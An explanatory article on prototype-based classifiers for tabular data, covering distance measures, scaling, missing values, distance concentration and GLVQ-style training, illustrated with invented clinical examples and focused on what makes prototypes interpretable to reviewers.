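# Prototype-based networks for tabular data, and what makes their prototypes meaningful to a human reviewer

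## What a prototype-based classifier does with a table

A prototype-based classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a new case to a class by measuring how close it is to stored reference cases, called prototypes. In a table, each case is a row, or record, and each column is a feature. A hospital might use such a model to predict a diagnosis from a patient's laboratory values, and a bank might use one to predict from a loan application whether the borrower will default. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, classify the method as a branch of case-based reasoning, which solves new problems using known solutions to similar old ones. They attribute its appeal to the fact that people also reason this way.

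### One patient and two prototypes

Suppose a clinic wants to use only fasting glucose and body mass index to predict which patients will develop diabetes within five years. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Fasting glucose (mmol/L) | Body mass index | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype A | 5.0 | 24 | stays free of diabetes |
| Prototype B | 6.8 | 32 | develops diabetes |
| New patient | 6.3 | 27 | ? |

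Glucose varies by fractions of a unit from patient to patient and body mass index by several units, so the model first divides each difference by the typical spread of its column, here 0.5 for glucose and 5 for body mass index. The squared distance from the new patient to prototype A is (1.3/0.5)² + (3/5)² = 6.76 + 0.36 = 7.12, and the squared distance to prototype B is (0.5/0.5)² + (5/5)² = 2.00. Under the nearest-prototype rule, the model gives a record the class of its closest prototype. B is closer, so the model predicts diabetes.

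Anyone with a pocket calculator can check that prediction and work out what would have reversed it. For a patient with a body mass index of 27, the two distances are equal at a glucose value of about 5.9, and the class changes below that. With more prototypes, the rule divides the space of possible patients into regions, one around each prototype, with flat borders between neighbours. Nova and Estévez (2015), in *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, regard these typical cases and their regions as the reason such models are easy to understand.

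### Where the designs differ

Real models differ from the clinic's scheme in where they place prototypes, how they measure distance, and how they turn distances into a class.

The clinic's prototypes are defined in the original features, the columns a reviewer reads. Neural networks usually define prototypes in a latent space instead. An encoder, a stack of network layers, turns each record into a vector of learned numbers, and the latent space is the space of all such vectors. Each prototype is a point in that space, and somebody has to translate it back into columns before a reviewer can read it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, used a latent space because similarity can be measured better there than on the raw inputs, at least for images, where comparing pixels directly tends to work poorly.

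They also warn that the word "prototype" has several meanings. In their network it is a point very close or identical to a training example, but elsewhere it may be an average of several examples that resembles none of them. A prototype that is a complete, real training record is called an exemplar. A prototype part covers only a few features, often as value ranges joined by "and". Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, give the example of an income between $15,000 and $25,000 and a debt above $5,000, which together amount to financial instability. Parts help when a record resembles different cases in different respects. Rudin and colleagues illustrate this with a strawberry cheesecake, whose topping matches a strawberry pancake recipe while the rest matches a plain cheesecake.

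Many models use the squared straight-line distance from the clinic example, with or without weights on the columns. The choice of distance overlaps with the choice of space because, as Rudin and colleagues point out, learning a latent space and taking ordinary distances there is mathematically the same as learning a new distance between the original records.

In the last step, the classification head turns distances or similarities into a class. It may apply the nearest-prototype rule, take a vote among several close prototypes, or compute a weighted sum over all of them. Li and colleagues use a weighted sum. They multiply the list of distances by a table of learned weights to get one score per class, then rescale the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The nearest-prototype rule is a special case with one prototype per class, where each class's score is minus the squared distance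 to its prototype. In the clinic example, the scores would be −7.12 and −2.00, which rescale to a 99.4% probability of diabetes. That figure depends only on the gap between the two squared distances and may not match how often such patients fall ill.

*A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) compares 13 published networks along these lines and finds that the differences are often slight. Most of the networks convert each distance into a similarity score that shrinks as the distance grows, then take a weighted sum of the scores.

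### From nearest neighbours to networks for tables

The k-nearest-neighbours classifier of the 1950s, the oldest of these methods, keeps every training record and gives a new record the majority class among the k closest. This can be slow, and the nearest record may represent its class poorly. Learning vector quantization, which Teuvo Kohonen introduced in the late 1980s, keeps only a few prototypes. Training pulls them towards records of their own class and pushes them away from others. Li and colleagues put prototypes inside an autoencoder, which encodes images as latent vectors and decodes them back into images. With 15 prototypes, their network correctly classified 99.22% of test images of handwritten digits, compared with 99.24% and 99.23% for two similar networks without the prototype layer. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018; final version 2019) introduced ProtoPNet,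 which compares patches of a photograph, such as a bird's head, with patches of training photographs. Instead of using a decoder, it replaces each learned prototype with the nearest real patch, a step called projection. Networks for tables came later. *ProtoGate* (Jiang, Margeloiu and colleagues, 2023) compares a patient with training records on a few selected columns. *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) introduced MEDIC, whose prototypes are parts made of value ranges.

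The neural branch can be dated earlier, since Saralajew and colleagues credit LeNet5 as the first such network. LeNet5 was a 1998 digit-recognition network whose final layer compared each input with a stored model of every class. Prototype parts for tables also predate the neural versions. The recipes in Rudin and colleagues' illustration come from the Bayesian Case Model, a 2014 statistical model that learned parts from structured data.

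### Deciding by prototypes, or picking them afterwards

Prototypes can also help people understand a model that doesn't use them. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) distinguishes prototypes that summarise a dataset, prototypes that explain a trained model, and prototypes that a model uses to make its decisions. If the clinic removes prototype B, the new patient's class changes, because only A remains. But if the clinic scored patients with a large collection of decision trees, and a separate program picked ten typical patients to show beside the scores, deleting those ten would not change any score.

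Researchers call an explanation post-hoc if a separate program produces it, and ante-hoc, or interpretable by design, if it is built into the classifier. Li and colleagues object to post-hoc explanation because one can easily produce several convincing but contradictory explanations of the same classification, none of which is the real reason for it. Chen and colleagues claim that ProtoPNet uses the explanations it displays to classify.

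The argument for the post-hoc route is that it lets a team keep whichever model predicts best. On tables that is often a gradient-boosted ensemble, a sequence of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. *XNNTab* (2025), which presents another interpretable network for tables, describes these ensembles as outperforming standard neural networks. Rudin and colleagues find smaller differences. They say that most algorithms predict about equally well on tables, and that even logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the columns, is hard to beat. Jiang and colleagues report that ProtoGate was more accurate than 14 other methods across seven biomedical tasks, but it is designed for tables with far more columns than records. For an ordinary table, there is little reason here to expect a prototype network to predict better than the alternatives, so the case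 for building one has to rest mainly on what people can do with its prototypes.

### Why a table is harder than a photograph

Most prototype networks in the literature learned from images, where neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same object. ProtoPNet relies on this when it reduces each bird photograph to a 7 by 7 grid, treats each cell as a candidate part, and compares every prototype with all 49 cells. A table's columns can be shuffled without losing information, so neighbouring columns need not belong together. Any subset of columns might form a meaningful part, and a table of 500 columns contains 124,750 pairs and about 20.7 million triples. A network for tables therefore has to find out which columns belong together before it can compare parts.

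Columns also hold different kinds of data, whereas every pixel records the same kind of quantity. Mixed units can change the prediction, as in the clinic example. Without the division by spread, the squared distance is 1.3² + 3² = 10.69 to prototype A and 0.5² + 5² = 25.25 to prototype B, so the model now predicts that the same patient will stay free of diabetes. Categories are even harder to compare, because there is no unit for measuring how far a widowed applicant is from a divorced one.

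A person recognises a bird at a glance but has to read a table row column by column. In the first of their two papers above, Karolczak and Stefanowski argue that a 500-column row far exceeds working memory, citing the familiar limit of about seven items, and they favour prototype parts for this reason. Their argument comes from general psychology, though, and they concede that the claimed cognitive benefits remain largely unproven in applied settings.

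One advantage of tables is that each column means something by itself, so a prototype in the original features needs no decoder. Rudin and colleagues add that a blend of several real records may still look realistic, while a blend of encoded images may not look like any photograph. For example, a glucose of 6.8 and a body mass index of 32 make sense to a clinician even if no patient at the clinic had exactly those values.

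Karolczak and Stefanowski call the number of attempts at prototype-part networks for tables "remarkably low". Much of what researchers know about prototype networks therefore comes from images. The differences above are reasons to recheck each finding on tables before relying on it.

### When the model counts as interpretable

According to Saralajew and colleagues, the older, shallow models (those without an encoder) are interpretable because their prototypes lie in the input space or map easily back to it, and because people can follow both the equations that measure distance and the rule that turns distances into a class. The clinic's model meets all three conditions.

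An encoder can make the distance to a prototype hard to interpret. Li and colleagues call their network's explanations faithful to what it computes, which is right in that the displayed distances do enter the decision. Saralajew and colleagues object that a deep network determines which inputs end up close together, and nobody can see why. They would call such models partially interpretable at best, and only if the head is well designed. The two sides seem to me to agree on the calculation but disagree about how much of it a person must be able to follow. In practice, a reviewer may misread why two cases match. Poché and colleagues give the example of two red, round objects that a person thinks match because of their colour, when the model relied on their shape. In a table, two patients may have the same age and sex, while the encoder placed them close together because of a liver enzyme.

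A weighted head can break the readable rule even when the distances are plain. ProtoPNet's formula converts a squared distance d² into a similarity score, which is the logarithm of (d² + 1)/d², apart from a tiny constant. With the clinic's squared distances, prototype B scores 0.41 and prototype A 0.13. If training had given A a weight of 4 and B a weight of 1 (again invented numbers), A would contribute 0.53 and win, although B is much closer. Saralajew and colleagues found a sign of this in PIPNet, an image network whose weights averaged 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. Weights that large can magnify faint similarities.

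A model can meet all three conditions and still be too complex for a reviewer to understand. An exemplar with 500 columns lies in the input space, and a sum of 500 squared differences is a clear formula, but no reviewer can take in either. For most tabular problems, Rudin and colleagues prefer a model whose whole calculation a person can follow, such as a small decision tree. Anyone who uses a prototype network that measures distance in a latent space therefore has to justify choosing it over such a model.

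### What the reviewer has to decide

According to Rudin and colleagues, an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it, but does not create trust by itself. A clinician deciding whether to accept a prediction for one patient needs to see the closest prototypes beside the patient's record, with the differences shown. In the clinic example, she would see that the patient is one typical spread below prototype B on both columns. She might also know something the table omits, such as a course of steroids that raised the glucose reading.

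Whoever approves the model for the whole clinic must read all the prototypes, check whether each describes a kind of patient who exists and belongs in the stated class, and look for kinds of patient that are missing. This review can expose flaws like the one Karolczak and Stefanowski describe, in which part of a prototype predicts financial risk from a range of applicant numbers combined with a time of day. Such a flaw would justify rejecting the model, however accurate its predictions had been.

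A design can be more useful for checking a single prediction than for deciding whether to approve the model. At prediction time, ProtoGate uses every training record as a prototype, with each record reduced to its selected columns. It can show a clinician the few records nearest to her patient, but the person approving the model gets a list as long as the training set.

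## Choosing how to measure the distance between two records

The nearest prototype depends on how the model measures distance. Scaling the columns reversed the prediction in the diabetes example, and it does the same for a 60-year-old patient with a blood creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. The model compares the patient with two prototypes (all numbers are invented).

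| | Age | Creatinine | Squared distance, raw | Squared distance, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy prototype | 45 | 0.9 | 225.01 | 1.04 |
| Kidney-disease prototype | 62 | 3.0 | 8.00 | 16.02 |

The raw squared distance is 15² + 0.1² = 225.01 to the healthy prototype and 2² + 2² = 8 to the kidney disease prototype, so the model predicts kidney disease for someone whose creatinine almost equals the healthy prototype's. Without scaling, a gap of two years counts as much as a tripling of creatinine. Dividing each difference by its column's standard deviation, here 15 years and 0.5 mg/dL, changes the squared distances to (15/15)² + (0.1/0.5)² = 1.04 and (2/15)² + (2/0.5)² = 16.02, which makes the healthy prototype the nearest.

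### Scaling skewed columns

Dividing by the standard deviation works less well on laboratory values, which are often skewed. Most patients fall in a narrow band, and a few very sick ones have values many times higher. Suppose a tenth of the training records came from dialysis patients with a creatinine near 8, and the rest had values near 1. The standard deviation would be 2.1, the scaled squared distances would be 1.00 and 0.92, and the model would predict kidney disease again. The patient's predicted class would then depend on how many dialysis patients were in the training data.

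Dividing by the range, the gap between a column's highest and lowest values, is even more sensitive to extreme values. Wilson and Martinez, in *Improved Heterogeneous Distance Functions* (1997), give the example of a column that runs from 0 to 10 except for one value of 50, possibly a typing error. Dividing by the range then shrinks almost every difference in that column to less than 0.2. They suggest using the standard deviation instead, or discarding the top and bottom few percent before measuring the range. Gower (1971), in *A General Coefficient of Similarity and Some of Its Properties*, had chosen the range because it was easier to calculate and because a standard deviation means little in a mixed population. The second reason still applies to the clinic, where a standard deviation of 2.1 describes neither the dialysis patients nor the others.

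Taking logarithms first often suits a value like creatinine. A rise from 1 to 2 then counts as much as a rise from 2 to 4, and extreme values affect the distance much less. Another option is to sort each column's values into percentile bins and treat the bins as categories, as *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data* (2021) does for health records. Outliers then don't distort the distances, but the lowest bin is as far from the second lowest as from the highest. Bins also create artificial boundaries. When Wilson and Martinez divided the sepal lengths of iris flowers into five equal intervals, 5.1 and 5.7 cm shared a bin and had a distance of zero, while 5.0 and 5.1 cm fell into different bins.

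These methods are all designed to give the columns similar influence, although some columns matter more than others. Wilson and Martinez note that bad scaling can accidentally raise accuracy if it increases the influence of an informative column. Learning the weights from the class labels is a more dependable way to weight columns unequally.

### Columns that repeat each other

Scaling does not help when two columns record nearly the same thing. Urea, another waste product, tends to rise with creatinine, so a distance that includes both columns counts kidney function twice. Suppose a patient differs from prototype P only in age, by 1.2 standard deviations, and from prototype Q only in kidney function, by 1 standard deviation. With creatinine as the only kidney measure, the squared distances are 1.44 to P and 1.00 to Q. Adding a urea column that moves in step with creatinine doubles the squared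 distance to Q to 2.00, and P becomes the nearest prototype.

The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this using the covariance matrix V, which contains the variance of each column and how strongly each pair of columns varies together. Up to a constant factor, the squared distance between records x and y is (x − y)ᵀV⁻¹(x − y). For two scaled columns with correlation r and differences a and b, this is (a² − 2rab + b²)/(1 − r²). If the correlation is 0.9 and the patient is 1 standard deviation above Q on both kidney measures, the two measures together add 1.05 to the squared distance, and Q is nearest again. If creatinine is 1 higher and urea 1 lower, they add 20, because that combination is rare.

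The correction makes the distance harder to interpret, because a reviewer can no longer tell how much each column contributes. It also needs a lot of data. For 500 columns, V contains 125,250 separate variances and covariances, and it has no inverse when the table has fewer records than columns. If two columns are near duplicates, dropping one is simpler and keeps the distance a sum that a person can check.

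### Missing values

Suppose the laboratory lost the creatinine result of the patient in the first example. If the model leaves the column out, only age remains, and the kidney-disease prototype is nearest because it is two years from the patient's age, while the healthy prototype is fifteen years away. Adding a fixed penalty for the missing value doesn't change which prototype is nearest, because it increases both distances by the same amount. If the model fills in the typical value of 1.0, the healthy prototype becomes the nearest because of a value that nobody measured.

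Missing values cause a different problem when the prototypes are exemplars from an incomplete table. Gower leaves out any column where either record has a missing value and averages over the rest. An exemplar with only its age filled in would then match every patient of that age perfectly, even patients who are far from each other. Wilson and Martinez instead set a column's distance to 1, close to the maximum on their scale, whenever either value is missing, so an exemplar with many missing values will seldom be the nearest.

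*Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data* sets the distance between two numeric values to 1 if one is missing and 0 if both are, so two patients who never had a test count as alike on it. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) mentions treating "missing" as a separate category. That can make sense if doctors skip the test when they see no sign of disease, because the missing value then tells us something about the patient, but it would mislead if the value was missing because the analyser had broken down. Wilson and Martinez tried more complicated ways of handling missing values and found little effect on accuracy. Even so, a reviewer needs to know which columns the comparison skipped, or she may mistake a match on age for a match on kidney function.

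### Categories

Numbering the categories of a column, say 1 for never-smokers, 2 for former smokers and 3 for current smokers, and then subtracting the codes makes the distance depend on the numbering. Gower's similarity avoids this by scoring each column k between 0 and 1 and averaging the scores:

S = (w₁s₁ + … + wₚsₚ) / (w₁ + … + wₚ)

For a numeric column, the score s is 1 − |x − y|/R, where x and y are the two records' values and R is the column's range. For a categorical column, s is 1 if the two records agree and 0 if they differ. The weight w is 1 if the records can be compared on that column and 0 if they cannot.

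Gower also allows a feature to have a weight of 0 when both records lack it, which matters for long lists of diagnoses. If a table has 40 diagnosis columns and two patients have two diagnoses each, one of them shared, the patients agree on 38 of the 40 columns and their similarity is 0.95. With a weight of 0 for the 37 diagnoses that neither patient has, their similarity is 1/3.

Wilson and Martinez use the class labels to decide how far apart two categories are. Their Heterogeneous Value Difference Metric, or HVDM, is the square root of the summed squares of one distance per column. For a numeric column, that distance is |x − y|/4σ, where σ is the standard deviation. Four standard deviations span about 95% of a normally distributed column, so most values fall between 0 and 1. For a category, the distance is

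√( Σ (P(c|x) − P(c|y))² )

summed over the classes c, where P(c|x) is the share of training records with category x that belong to class c. Two categories are close if they go with similar class rates. In their example of sorting apples from other objects, red is closer to green than to blue.

We can compare the two methods by adding smoking to the creatinine example. The patient and the kidney-disease prototype are former smokers, and the healthy prototype has never smoked. In the invented training table, ages span 60 years and creatinine spans 5 mg/dL, and their standard deviations are still 15 years and 0.5 mg/dL. Kidney disease affects 20% of former smokers and 15% of never-smokers.

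| | Gower similarity to healthy | Gower similarity to kidney disease | HVDM distance to healthy | HVDM distance to kidney disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Creatinine | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Smoking | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Overall | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

The kidney-disease prototype is closer under Gower's similarity, but the healthy prototype is closer under HVDM. The smoking column alone causes this disagreement. Without it, Gower's similarity would be 0.87 to the healthy prototype and 0.78 to the kidney-disease one. *Hybrid Density- and Partition-based Clustering Algorithm for Data with Mixed-type Variables* (2019) describes this as a general tendency. Categorical columns get much more weight because they always contribute the minimum or maximum difference, while numeric differences usually fall somewhere between. Wilson and Martinez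 checked how well HVDM balances the two types of column on 15 mixed tables, and found an average distance of 0.299 for numeric columns and 0.313 for categorical ones.

On 35 tables with categorical columns, a nearest-neighbour classifier averaged 83.38% accuracy with HVDM, 80.11% with a distance that, like Gower's, scores categories as match or mismatch, and 79.44% with ordinary distance on categories coded as numbers. Four tables account for about four-fifths of HVDM's lead over match-or-mismatch scoring, and three of those are artificial puzzles. There was no clear winner on the medical tables. HVDM gained about two points on the Hungarian heart-disease data and lost more than five on the heart data from Long Beach.

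HVDM can also confuse a reviewer. If widowed and divorced applicants in a loan table default at the same rate, the distance between the two categories is zero, so the model would treat them as a perfect match even though the reviewer sees a difference. A category with only one training record has class rates of 0% and 100%, which may be due to chance. Karolczak and Stefanowski add that HVDM captures only basic relationships among the inputs. It measures each column separately, so it would miss, for instance, an effect of smoking that appears only in older patients.

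Wilson and Martinez extended the idea to numeric columns. In their example, candidates who are too short and too tall for a fighter plane count as similar because neither group makes good pilots. With data from laboratory tests, the same method could match a patient with dangerously low potassium to a prototype with dangerously high potassium. This match may predict an outcome well, but a clinician would probably not call the two patients alike.

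### Why distances become nearly equal in wide tables

As a table gains columns unrelated to the class, the nearest and farthest records become almost equally distant from a new record. Beyer and colleagues gave conditions for this effect, called distance concentration, in 1999, and Aggarwal and colleagues built on their theorem in 2001. Let D be the distance from a new record to a randomly chosen one, and Dmin and Dmax the distances to the nearest and farthest of a fixed number of records. If the variance of (D / mean of D) goes to zero as columns are added, then (Dmax − Dmin)/Dmin also goes to zero. Independent columns of similar spread meet this condition because the mean distance grows with the square root of the number of columns, while the spread of the distances stays about the same.

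We can show this effect in the creatinine example by adding columns of random noise to the patient and both prototypes, with each value drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each column adds 2 on average to each squared distance, because the variances of the two records' noise values add up.

| Irrelevant columns | Average squared distance to healthy | Average squared distance to kidney disease | Ratio of the distances | Chance that kidney disease is nearer |
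|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 16.02 | 3.92 | 0% |
| 10 | 21.04 | 36.02 | 1.31 | about 8% |
| 100 | 201.04 | 216.02 | 1.04 | about 33% |
| 1,000 | 2,001.04 | 2,016.02 | 1.004 | about 45% |

The gap between the squared distances stays at 15 on average, but its random variation grows with the square root of the number of columns. With 1,000 irrelevant columns, choosing the nearest prototype is little better than chance. This calculation assumes that the prototypes are exemplars with noise of their own. Prototypes that average many records sit near the middle of every irrelevant column, so the noise adds nearly the same amount to both distances and mostly cancels.

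Changing the distance formula does not solve the problem. *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (Peng, Gui and Wu, 2024) finds that nearest-neighbour search loses its meaning in high dimensions with cosine distance and with Minkowski distances, which include straight-line and city-block distance. However, *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) shows that for independent, evenly spread columns, a smaller exponent in the Minkowski formula gives more contrast between near and far records. This favours city-block distance, which adds up absolute differences, over straight-line distance, which adds up squared differences.

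Real tables often do not meet the theorem's conditions. According to *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search*, distances concentrate more slowly when columns depend on each other, and records made up mostly of zeros keep more contrast. *The Exploitation of Distance Distributions for Clustering* (2021) notes that the result also does not apply when the distribution of distances has several peaks, as it does when the records form clusters, with some in the new patient's group and others in distant groups.

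Clusters in the data help a model choose the right class more than they help it choose which case to display. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) summarises the 1999 analysis as finding that all records in one cluster can be about equally far from a new record, so the single nearest one means little. It also reports that nearest-neighbour classifiers remain reasonably accurate in high dimensions. A model could therefore place a patient in the right group and still show the clinician a largely arbitrary member of it.

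*The Curse Revisited* (2021) argues that distances are meaningful when they carry information about the underlying truth, and that concentration cannot show whether they do. The invented example supports this. If the table has ten independent pairs of columns, each separating the prototypes as much as age and creatinine do, and 1,000 irrelevant columns, the ratio of the distances is 1.04, the same as with one informative pair and 100 irrelevant columns. But the chance of a wrong ranking falls from about 33% to about 9%.

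Distances in a wide table can still rank neighbours well when many columns are informative, so Karolczak and Stefanowski seem to generalise too far when they call similarity in a raw, wide table mathematically unstable because distances concentrate. Their worry fits tables where most columns are irrelevant. For those tables, a builder can drop columns, learn weights for them, select them separately for each record, or measure distance in a latent space.

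### How much the choice changes

Builders most often compare three distances: Euclidean, the straight-line distance; Manhattan, the sum of the absolute differences; and cosine, which compares the proportions between a record's values and ignores their overall size. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Empowered Prototype Learning for Zero and Few-Shot Tasks on Tabular Data*, tried all three on ten tables on subjects such as income, credit risk and heart disease. They asked a language model for typical column values in each class, averaged the answers into one prototype per class, and in some runs mixed in a few labelled records. The scores below are AUC values, the percent chance that the model ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member, so guessing would score 50.

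| | Euclidean | Manhattan | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tables, no labelled records | 74.73 | 75.66 | 74.63 |
| Average of ten tables, 64 labelled records | 79.97 | 80.09 | 79.96 |
| Income table, no labelled records | 83.72 | 87.53 | 83.84 |
| Bank marketing table, no labelled records | 82.93 | 80.22 | 82.89 |

The choice of distance makes little difference on average, and labelled records reduce that difference further. On a single table, however, it can shift results by about four points in either direction, so it makes sense to try more than one. The study covers only very small training sets and one way of making prototypes, and its findings may not apply to a model trained on thousands of records.

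Wilson and Martinez likewise found that their three distances performed about equally well on purely numeric tables and differed only when the tables included categories. The two studies suggest that how to handle categories deserves more of a builder's time than the choice between Euclidean and Manhattan distance.

Models that use different distance measures can be equally accurate and still show reviewers different cases. Suppose a patient with kidney disease is close to two kidney-disease prototypes. Prototype K differs from the patient by 2 standard deviations on one column, and prototype L differs by 1 standard deviation on each of three columns. Both match the patient on all other columns. L is nearer by Euclidean distance (1.73 versus 2.00), but K is nearer by Manhattan distance (2 versus 3). Both prototypes give the right class, so the choice between them doesn't affect accuracy.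 But it determines whether the clinician sees a case with one large discrepancy or one with several small ones, and the large discrepancy might make her doubt the comparison.

Cosine distance ignores magnitude, so it can match a mildly abnormal patient with one in severe kidney failure. If one patient's creatinine and urea are both half a standard deviation above average and another's are both three standard deviations above, the cosine distance between them on those two columns is zero.

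Wang and colleagues used one prototype per class, so a change of nearest prototype always meant a change of class, and they could not have detected a switch within a class like the one between K and L. A builder with several prototypes per class can check for such switches by applying two equally accurate distance measures to the same held-out records and counting how often the nearest prototype changes. The builder can then ask clinicians which of the two prototype cases they would call similar to the record.

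## Learning whole-record prototypes in the original features

In the creatinine example, the two prototypes were given, but a builder has to learn them from records with known classes. The most direct way is to make each prototype a complete row of column values and adjust those values during training, as generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ) does. Sato and Yamada developed GLVQ in *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization* (1995) to stop prototypes from drifting away from the data, as they could in Kohonen's learning vector quantization.

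### How GLVQ moves its prototypes

For each training record, GLVQ finds the nearest prototype of the record's own class and the nearest prototype of any other class. With d⁺ and d⁻ as the squared distances to these two, the relative distance is

μ = (d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻)

μ lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the model classifies the record correctly. Suppose the 60-year-old patient from the creatinine example is healthy. The scaled squared distances were 1.04 to the healthy prototype and 16.02 to the kidney-disease prototype, so μ is −14.98/17.06, or −0.88. A patient equally far from both prototypes would have a μ of 0.

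The cost that training reduces is the sum of f(μ) over all training records, where f is a function that rises with μ. Training takes one record x at a time and moves its two prototypes a little:

w⁺ ← w⁺ + α f′(μ) · d⁻/(d⁺ + d⁻)² · (x − w⁺)

w⁻ ← w⁻ − α f′(μ) · d⁺/(d⁺ + d⁻)² · (x − w⁻)

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the two prototypes, α is the step size and f′ is the slope of f. The first line moves the right prototype towards the record, and the second moves the wrong one away. If f(μ) = μ and α = 1, far larger than a builder would choose, the healthy prototype moves 5.5% of the way to the patient and its age rises from 45 to 45.8. The kidney-disease prototype moves away by only 0.4% of the gap, which raises its creatinine from 3.000 to 3.007.

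In LVQ2.1, the version of Kohonen's method that Sato and Yamada aimed to improve, both prototypes move by the same fraction of their distance to the record. The wrong prototype is usually farther away, so the push is longer than the pull, and over many steps the prototypes drift apart. In GLVQ, the pull for this patient is 3.9 times as long as the push. Sato and Yamada found that on an artificial two-class problem, the gap between the prototypes kept growing under LVQ2.1 but stayed constant under rules like GLVQ's.

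For f they used an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−μt)), where t is the training time. Its slope peaks at μ = 0, and the peak narrows as training goes on. At t = 10, a patient with a μ of −0.88 has about 1/1,600 of the influence of a patient on the border. In their tests, this curve produced fewer errors than a straight line. But borderline records largely determine where the prototypes end up, so a prototype may mark the border well without resembling a typical patient.

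Sato and Yamada then tried GLVQ on 500 printed Chinese characters in 13 fonts, with one prototype per character. GLVQ misclassified 0.05% of the test characters, compared with 0.11% for LVQ2.1 and 0.23% for prototypes that were class averages. Refusing to classify the 0.08% of characters with a μ of −0.02 or higher would have removed every error. A clinic could use the same rule to refer patients whose classification is uncertain to a doctor.

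However, μ can also be near zero because a patient is far from both prototypes. Suppose the patient's potassium, in a third column, is 10 standard deviations from both prototypes. That adds 100 to each squared distance, and μ rises from −0.88 to −0.07, although the patient is no closer to the border than before. A doctor who receives such a case needs to see the distances themselves to know whether the patient resembles both prototypes or neither.

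### Learning which columns matter

Scaling gives the columns similar influence. A builder who wants unequal weights can learn them together with the prototypes.

Nova and Estévez give the update for a version with one weight per column. For each training record, a column's weight falls in proportion to

d⁻ (x − w⁺)² − d⁺ (x − w⁻)²

where x, w⁺ and w⁻ are now the values in that column alone. For the healthy patient, this is 16.02 × 1.00 − 1.04 × 0.02 = 16.0 for age and 16.02 × 0.04 − 1.04 × 16.00 = −16.0 for creatinine. Age loses as much weight as creatinine gains, because the patient differs from the right prototype mainly in age and from the wrong one mainly in creatinine.

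*Adaptive relevance matrices in learning vector quantization* (Schneider, Biehl and Hammer, 2009) introduced generalized matrix LVQ (GMLVQ), which also learns weights for pairs of columns. Its squared distance, (x − w)ᵀΛ(x − w), has the same form as the squared Mahalanobis distance, but training chooses the relevance matrix Λ to separate the classes. The builder writes Λ as ΩᵀΩ and trains Ω, so that squared distances can't become negative. After each step, the builder usually rescales Λ so that its diagonal adds up to 1.

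The diagonal entries of Λ are the weights of individual columns, and the other entries are the weights of pairs of columns. For two columns with differences a and b, the squared distance is λ₁₁a² + 2λ₁₂ab + λ₂₂b². In an invented example, creatinine and urea each have a weight of 0.5 and their pair entry is −0.4. A patient who is 1 standard deviation above the prototype on both has a squared distance of 0.2. If creatinine is 1 standard deviation above and urea is 1 below, the squared distance is 1.8. Deviations in opposite directions add more to the distance when the pair entry is negative, and deviations in the same direction add more when it is positive.

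Schneider, Bunte and colleagues (2010), in *Regularization in Matrix Relevance Learning*, found that training tends to put too much weight on a few columns. On records of 768 women of Pima heritage, with eight columns and a diabetes label, the version with column weights and one prototype per class soon relied on plasma glucose alone. They call this medically plausible, but the result doesn't show that the other seven columns were useless. The loss can keep falling as the gap between d⁺ and d⁻ widens, so training may drop a column that adds little to the gap even if it helps to classify some patients.

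Their remedy is a penalty that grows as the weights become more unequal. At its best setting, the penalty slightly reduced the error on held-out records, to 25.2% with column weights and 23.4% with a full matrix. The column-weight version was very sensitive to the size of the penalty, and a penalty that was somewhat too large made it perform worse than no penalty. If one column dominates the matrix, a reviewer should ask the builder to retrain the model with the penalty before concluding that the disease depends on that column.

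### Why correlated columns make the weights misleading

Suppose a table stores creatinine twice, once in mg/dL and once in µmol/L. After scaling, each patient has the same value z in both columns. A row of Ω multiplies each column by a coefficient and adds the results, so many different pairs of coefficients give the same total.

| Coefficients in Ω | Diagonal entry, first column | Diagonal entry, second column |
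|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 and −2 | 9 | 4 |

All four models compute the same distances and give every patient the same class. But a reviewer reading the diagonal might conclude that only the first column matters, only the second does, both matter a little, or both matter a great deal. Rescaling the matrix multiplies all the distances by the same factor and doesn't remove the ambiguity.

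Strickert, Hammer and colleagues pointed out in *Regularization and improved interpretation of linear data mappings and adaptive distance measures* (2013) that linear mappings need not be unique in high-dimensional data. According to Schulz, Mokbel and colleagues in *Inferring Feature Relevances from Metric Learning*, the random starting values of the mapping's matrix then largely determine which columns appear important. Accuracy on new patients can also suffer. For example, if a data-entry error shifts only the first creatinine column by 0.1 standard deviations, the model with coefficients 3 and −2 for the two creatinine columns shifts the patient by 0.3.

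An earlier remedy chooses the equivalent model with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which in the table is the one with coefficients 0.5 and 0.5. This gives a unique answer but splits importance among correlated columns. With ten copies of creatinine, each coefficient would be 0.1 and each diagonal entry 0.01. A reviewer could dismiss all ten, although together they have the same effect as a single column with an entry of 1.

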